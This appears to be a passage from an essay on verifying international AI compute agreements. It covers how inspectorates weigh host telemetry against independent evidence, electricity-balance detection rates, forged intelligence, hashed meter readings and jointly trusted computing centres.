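| 0% | 2.2% | 89% |
| 50% | 19% | 80% |
| 90% | 29% | 45% |

If cheats usually falsify their telemetry, reassuring readings are almost no evidence of compliance. Incriminating readings still count, because few operators would invent them. The inspectorate doesn't know how often cheats falsify telemetry, and the operator chooses whether to do it. Even if the inspectorate assumed that half of cheats do, reassuring telemetry would lower its estimated probability of a violation to just below the alarm level. An operator who knew this would falsify its telemetry every time. A flat rule that host data can't cancel an alarm is therefore safer than giving that data a reduced weight.

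The operator might still be innocent. Its logs might show that it was testing finished models in bulk, which can produce a similar rhythm. Inspectors could then re-run a random sample of that work on their own computers and check whether it reproduces the rhythm and accounts for the chips involved. They would use the logs to choose what to test, but rely on the test results to resolve the alarm.

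Using two scores also creates more false alarms. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would trigger at least one of them up to 2% of the time.

The choice of 20% as the alarm level is political. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as War on the Rocks points out.

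### Scarce data and lost accuracy

One objection to these rules is that inspectorates have little data of their own. Public pictures of nuclear equipment are so rare that researchers at Sandia added computer-generated images to real ones to train models to recognise uranium containers, according to *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) reports that simulations also provide training and test data for software that checks used fuel. A host state cannot easily alter an inspectorate's simulation, but the simulation may omit features specific to a real site.

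Baker and colleagues propose recording permitted work on the inspectorate's own chips. This would be affordable, since one $4 million rack would cost less than 0.1% as much as the example site's hardware. The inspectorate could use these recordings mainly for setting thresholds and testing, and use host recordings for more of the training.

Ignoring host data altogether would make hidden power use harder to detect. In the earlier electricity balance, inspectors had an 85% chance of detecting 3 hidden megawatts, because the declaration helped them estimate the power needed for the declared work to within about 1 megawatt. Suppose that without the declaration they could only multiply the number of chips by a typical power draw, with a standard error of 5 megawatts. Including the meter's error, the chance of detection would fall to Φ(3 ÷ 5.02 − 1.645), or 15%.

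But the declaration helps only if it is honest. If the operator overstates the power its work needs by 3 megawatts, the balance that uses the declaration raises an alarm 5% of the time, the same as at an honest site. The independent balance still has a 15% chance of detecting the hidden work. By calculating both, the inspectorate keeps the high detection rate against cheats who don't inflate their declarations and some chance of catching those who do.

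### Secret intelligence and forged accusations

Some independent evidence comes from intelligence services, which may refuse to show how they obtained it. If they do, the accused state cannot answer the evidence properly, and the inspectorate cannot fully explain a score that depends on it. In North Korea and at Turquzabad, foreign intelligence services pointed to suspicious sites, but the IAEA also had samples its own inspectors had taken. An AI inspectorate could likewise use secret intelligence to decide where to look and keep it out of the score. This helps only if the state then lets inspectors in, and North Korea did not.

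A rival could also supply forged evidence against an honest state. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The agency compared their format and signatures with other letters from Niger's government and announced in March that they were not authentic. The United States had apparently passed on someone else's forgery. An inspectorate should therefore record who supplied each accusation and score the accused site without the accuser's data as well as with it.

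The inspectorate or one of its staff might fabricate evidence. Chained signatures would stop either side from inventing a reading on its own, and Cankaya also proposes that both sides check that the air-gap sensors work as specified. The host could use its copy of the network taps' output to show that somebody had later altered a record.

### What the host could check

A War on the Rocks article proposes that the host should have more than a copy and be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, a requirement it calls "filterability". Even a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI systems might infer more from the same archive. The article acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether monitoring of frontier computing could meet this requirement against a state.

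The demand conflicts with the IAEA's practice of withholding readings until the operator has filed its declaration. As a compromise, a sealed meter could store its readings on site and send out only a hash of them. Once the operator had filed, the meter would release the readings to both sides, who could check them against the hash. Operators would have to file daily, because a 29-day training run could finish before a monthly declaration was due.

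It also conflicts with the proposal to keep old versions of the training data. Deleting them protects the host's secrets but destroys the evidence inspectors would need to find poisoned recordings later.

### Jointly trusted computing centres

Keeping the archive in a computing centre that neither side controls alone might reduce this conflict. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without revealing private data. They think that, with a serious effort, this centre and special verification hardware in the monitored data centres could make rules on AI development verifiable within a few years.

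The operator would send its job records to the centre, and the inspectorate would send its monitoring model. The centre would release only an agreed result, such as the two scores. Two whole-number percentages contain fewer than 14 bits of information, so they would reveal very little about the operator's work.

In Cankaya's design, several different processors would repeat each calculation in an isolated facility, and the parties would compare the results. If each side supplied one processor, a disagreement would show that at least one result was wrong, but not which one. A third processor from another country could help identify the wrong one. Cankaya would consider switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. These proofs can establish a claim about data without revealing the data.

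Neither design can correct a false record. If the operator submits a forged job log, the centre will correctly calculate a misleading score from it. The log therefore has to enter the centre with its source label, so that the centre can also calculate a score without the log.
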